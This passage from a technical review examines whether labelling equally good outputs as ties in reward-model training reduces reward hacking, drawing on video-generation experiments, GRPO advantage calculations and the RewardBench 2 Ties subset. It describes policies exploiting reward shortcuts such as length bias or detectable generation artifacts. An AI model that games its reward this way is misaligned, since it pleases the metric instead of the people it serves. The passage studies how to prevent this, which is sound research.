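Crome's lead grew with the number of responses because fewer comparisons ended in a tie, but the share of decided comparisons that it won did not change. That share should have risen if the ordinary model had become much easier to exploit as the selection grew stronger.

### Ties between videos that pass

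Lian and colleagues ran the clearest test of this idea. They had people mark 250,000 generated videos as pass or fail on qualities such as whether bodies looked deformed. They then paired passing videos with failing ones to make 350,000 wins, and paired passing videos with each other to make 150,000 ties. The ties needed no extra annotation, and the researchers trained on them with labels of 0.5.

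They chose not to label pairs of failing videos as ties. Two videos can both fail even though one shows a slightly bent finger and the other a melting face, and a tie would train the reward model to ignore that difference.

They then used reinforcement learning to train a video generator against each reward model. VBench2's human fidelity score covers anatomy, clothing and whether a person's identity stays consistent. The motion quality score comes from another team's reward model.

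| Training data for the reward model | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | – | 0.843 | −0.098 |
| Wins only | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
| Wins and passing ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Wins, passing ties and failing ties | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Adding passing ties hardly changed the reward model's accuracy but doubled the generator's gain in human fidelity. This would be expected if the ties had removed high scores that a generator could exploit. The comparison isolates the effect of ties better than the language experiments do, because both reward models used the same human judgments.

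About four-fifths of the added human fidelity came from more consistent identities. The benefit doesn't depend on one model design, because passing ties also raised human fidelity, from 0.867 to 0.886, when the researchers extracted the reward from the model differently. That gain was spread more evenly over anatomy, clothing and identity.

The evidence against including failing ties is less clear, because the version that included them also used a different loss. That loss gives ties their own probability, while the version with only passing ties used half-labels. Either change could have caused the worse result. Testing half-labels on both kinds of tie would separate the two effects.

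The experiment also did not measure reward hacking directly. The researchers used automatic metrics to compare the finished generators. They could have plotted human judgments against the reward during training to see whether the two diverged later when the reward model had learned from ties than when it had not.

### Easy wins that ties leave unchecked

Ties limit the score differences between tied items, but a model can also learn a shortcut from wins that are too easy. In *Reward Lightning*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a video reward model on 64,390 pairs with a Rao–Kupper loss. In 12,000 of the pairs, the winner was real footage and the loser was a generated video. The model could rank these pairs correctly by detecting superficial signs of generated video, and it became less sensitive to fine differences between two generated videos.

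The researchers limited how far training pushed rewards apart on easy pairs, without labeling those pairs as ties. They kept a running average of the reward difference on close pairs, and once the difference on an easy pair passed that average, the pair no longer affected training.

Accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench, a test that includes tied pairs, was 62.2% without the cap and 72.2% with it. A generator trained against the capped reward model scored 95.3, compared with 90.8 without the cap. By contrast, replacing the ordinary loss with the Rao–Kupper loss raised accuracy by 0.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the benchmark and on whether it counted ties.

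These results suggest that, for this dataset, controlling easy wins mattered more than modelling ties. Cheng and colleagues report no generator trained against a reward model that was trained with the ordinary loss, so they don't show whether the tie loss made the reward harder to exploit. The paper is also unclear about how it combines the cap with the tie loss, because its formula for the capped loss has no term for ties.

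### How policy training can undo a near-tie

A reward model can learn to score good responses almost equally and still lead a policy to prefer one of them strongly. The cause is a step in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The policy writes a group of responses to one prompt, and the method turns each reward r into an advantage, which determines how strongly training makes that response more or less likely:

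advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

The division removes the scale of the rewards. The table gives original calculations for four groups of four responses.

| Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| 2.00, 2.01, 2.02, 2.03 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 |
| −2, 2, 3, 6 | −1.49, −0.09, 0.26, 1.31 |
| −2, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 | −1.73, 0.48, 0.54, 0.70 |

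A group with rewards from 2.00 to 2.03 gets the same advantages as one with rewards from 0 to 3. If the difference of 0.03 comes from a slight bias towards longer answers, training favours longer answers as strongly as it would favour much better ones.

Near-ties do help when a group also contains a bad response. In the last two rows, bringing the three good responses' scores closer together cuts the top one's advantage from 1.31 to 0.70 and gives the other two a clear positive advantage. Training then mostly discourages the bad response instead of favoring one good response over the others. Lian and colleagues, who trained their generator with a version of GRPO, also found that the top-ranked videos had smaller advantages when the reward model had learned from ties.

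This protection fades as the policy improves. Once most groups contain only good responses, no bad response keeps the standard deviation high, so tiny differences count fully again. Reward hacking is also most likely after long training.

Pref-GRPO, a 2025 method for training image generators, addresses this amplification of small differences. It has a model compare every pair of images in a group and uses each image's win rate as its reward. But if the model ranks four nearly equal images consistently, their win rates are 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, which give the same advantages as before. The method helps if close comparisons come out differently from one group to the next, so that the errors average out over training. A comparison model that could label a pair as a tie would solve the problem more directly, because four equal images would all have a win rate of ½ and training would not change their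 probabilities.

A developer could also skip the division by the standard deviation. With rewards from 2.00 to 2.03, the largest advantage would then be 0.015, and the KL penalty would easily outweigh it. Alternatively, the developer could treat a group as a tie if its rewards span less than a chosen threshold.

### Testing reward models on equally good answers

RewardBench 2, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, has a subset called Ties that tests whether a reward model treats good answers alike. Standard accuracy tests can't show this. Each question in the subset, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, has several correct answers. A reward model should score every correct color above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

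Suppose a model scores the correct answers "red" and "indigo" at 3 and 2, and the wrong answer "brown" at −1. The correct answers differ by 1, and the lower of them scores 3 more than the wrong answer, so the model passes. If "red" scored 8, the model would still rank both correct answers above the wrong one, but it would fail the test of spread because their scores would differ by 6.

Because the test compares two differences from the same model, the scale of the model's scores doesn't affect the result.

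The questions are much simpler than most of what people ask a chatbot, since all the correct colors are equally correct, while two good essays nearly always differ in some way. A model could pass by recognizing short correct answers and still overrate long or heavily formatted essays. Passing also doesn't protect a policy trained with GRPO if all the responses in a group are correct.

### False ties and flat rewards

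The strongest practical objection to training on ties is that some pairs labelled as ties differ in quality. In the video data from Lian and colleagues, the labels don't distinguish between two passing videos, even if one is better. Training with a tie label of 0.5 then pushes the difference between their scores towards zero, so the generator gets a weaker signal to improve once its videos pass.

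The researchers suggest checking each quality before creating ties. Ties are suitable if two videos that pass are equally good in that respect, or almost so, but not if a pass means only that a video cleared some threshold. A hand with the normal number of fingers leaves little room for improvement in that respect, but a video that passes "explains the topic clearly" could be anything from adequate to excellent.

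The scoring rule in *Reward Lightning* can hide differences between tied videos. Annotators rated each video from 1 to 3 for how well it matched the prompt, for motion and for visual quality, and the researchers weighted these ratings 2, 2 and 1. They called a pair a tie if the weighted totals differed by at most 1, so one video could be a full grade better in visual quality and still tie.

Off-topic ties carry a similar risk. Even when both responses are off-topic, a clear one is better than a garbled one, and a harmless poem is better than dangerous instructions. Labeling such pairs as ties discourages the reward model from learning these differences. In RRM's own results, accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%, which gave some reason for concern. But when Srivastava and colleagues applied the method to other data, reasoning accuracy rose for five of their six reward models, so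 the drop doesn't seem to be a general effect of the method.

Even correct ties could slow learning if they shrink the differences between rewards too much. Lian and colleagues found a related problem when they added a loss that trained the reward model to classify videos as pass or fail. The model's accuracy barely changed, but the average reward gap between passing and failing videos fell from 3.72 to 2.97. The generator's motion quality score then dropped from 0.330 to 0.115.

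The researchers blame the smaller lead, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation and shrinking every difference by the same factor wouldn't affect training. The added classification loss more likely changed the relative spacing of the scores by pushing them into two clusters. That would hide which failing videos were nearly acceptable, which a generator needs to know while it still often fails. Passing ties don't compress the failing scores, which may be why they helped when the classification loss did harm.

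### From video to text

The best evidence that ties reduce reward hacking comes from video, where many flaws are easy to define. People can often agree on whether a body looks deformed, and two videos without deformities are equal in that respect. The quality of a written answer depends on the user and can usually be improved further, so two acceptable answers labeled as tied are more likely to differ in quality.

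Text also offers more ways, besides ties, to keep a model from relying on a shortcut. RRM got most of its gain from additional wins, and ordinary preference data already contains many comparisons between good responses. Ties could still be useful where those comparisons are missing, for example when a developer trains only on clear wins or converts pass/fail checks into preference pairs.

The language experiments leave the effect of ties on policies uncertain because none compared policies trained with and without ties over the course of optimization. Zhu and colleagues tracked a true reward during optimization but did not use tie labels. Liu, Xiong and colleagues trained policies with and without ties but compared them at only one stage of training. Srivastava and colleagues isolated the effect of ties only on the reward model's accuracy.

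Researchers could extend the experiment outlined for MultiPref by training three reward models, one with the ties, one without them, and one with an equal number of extra wins in their place. They would then train a policy against each reward model. If ties reduce reward hacking, people's ratings of the policy's responses should keep rising for longer under the reward model that learned from ties. Running the experiment with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation would show whether this step of policy training cancels the benefit.
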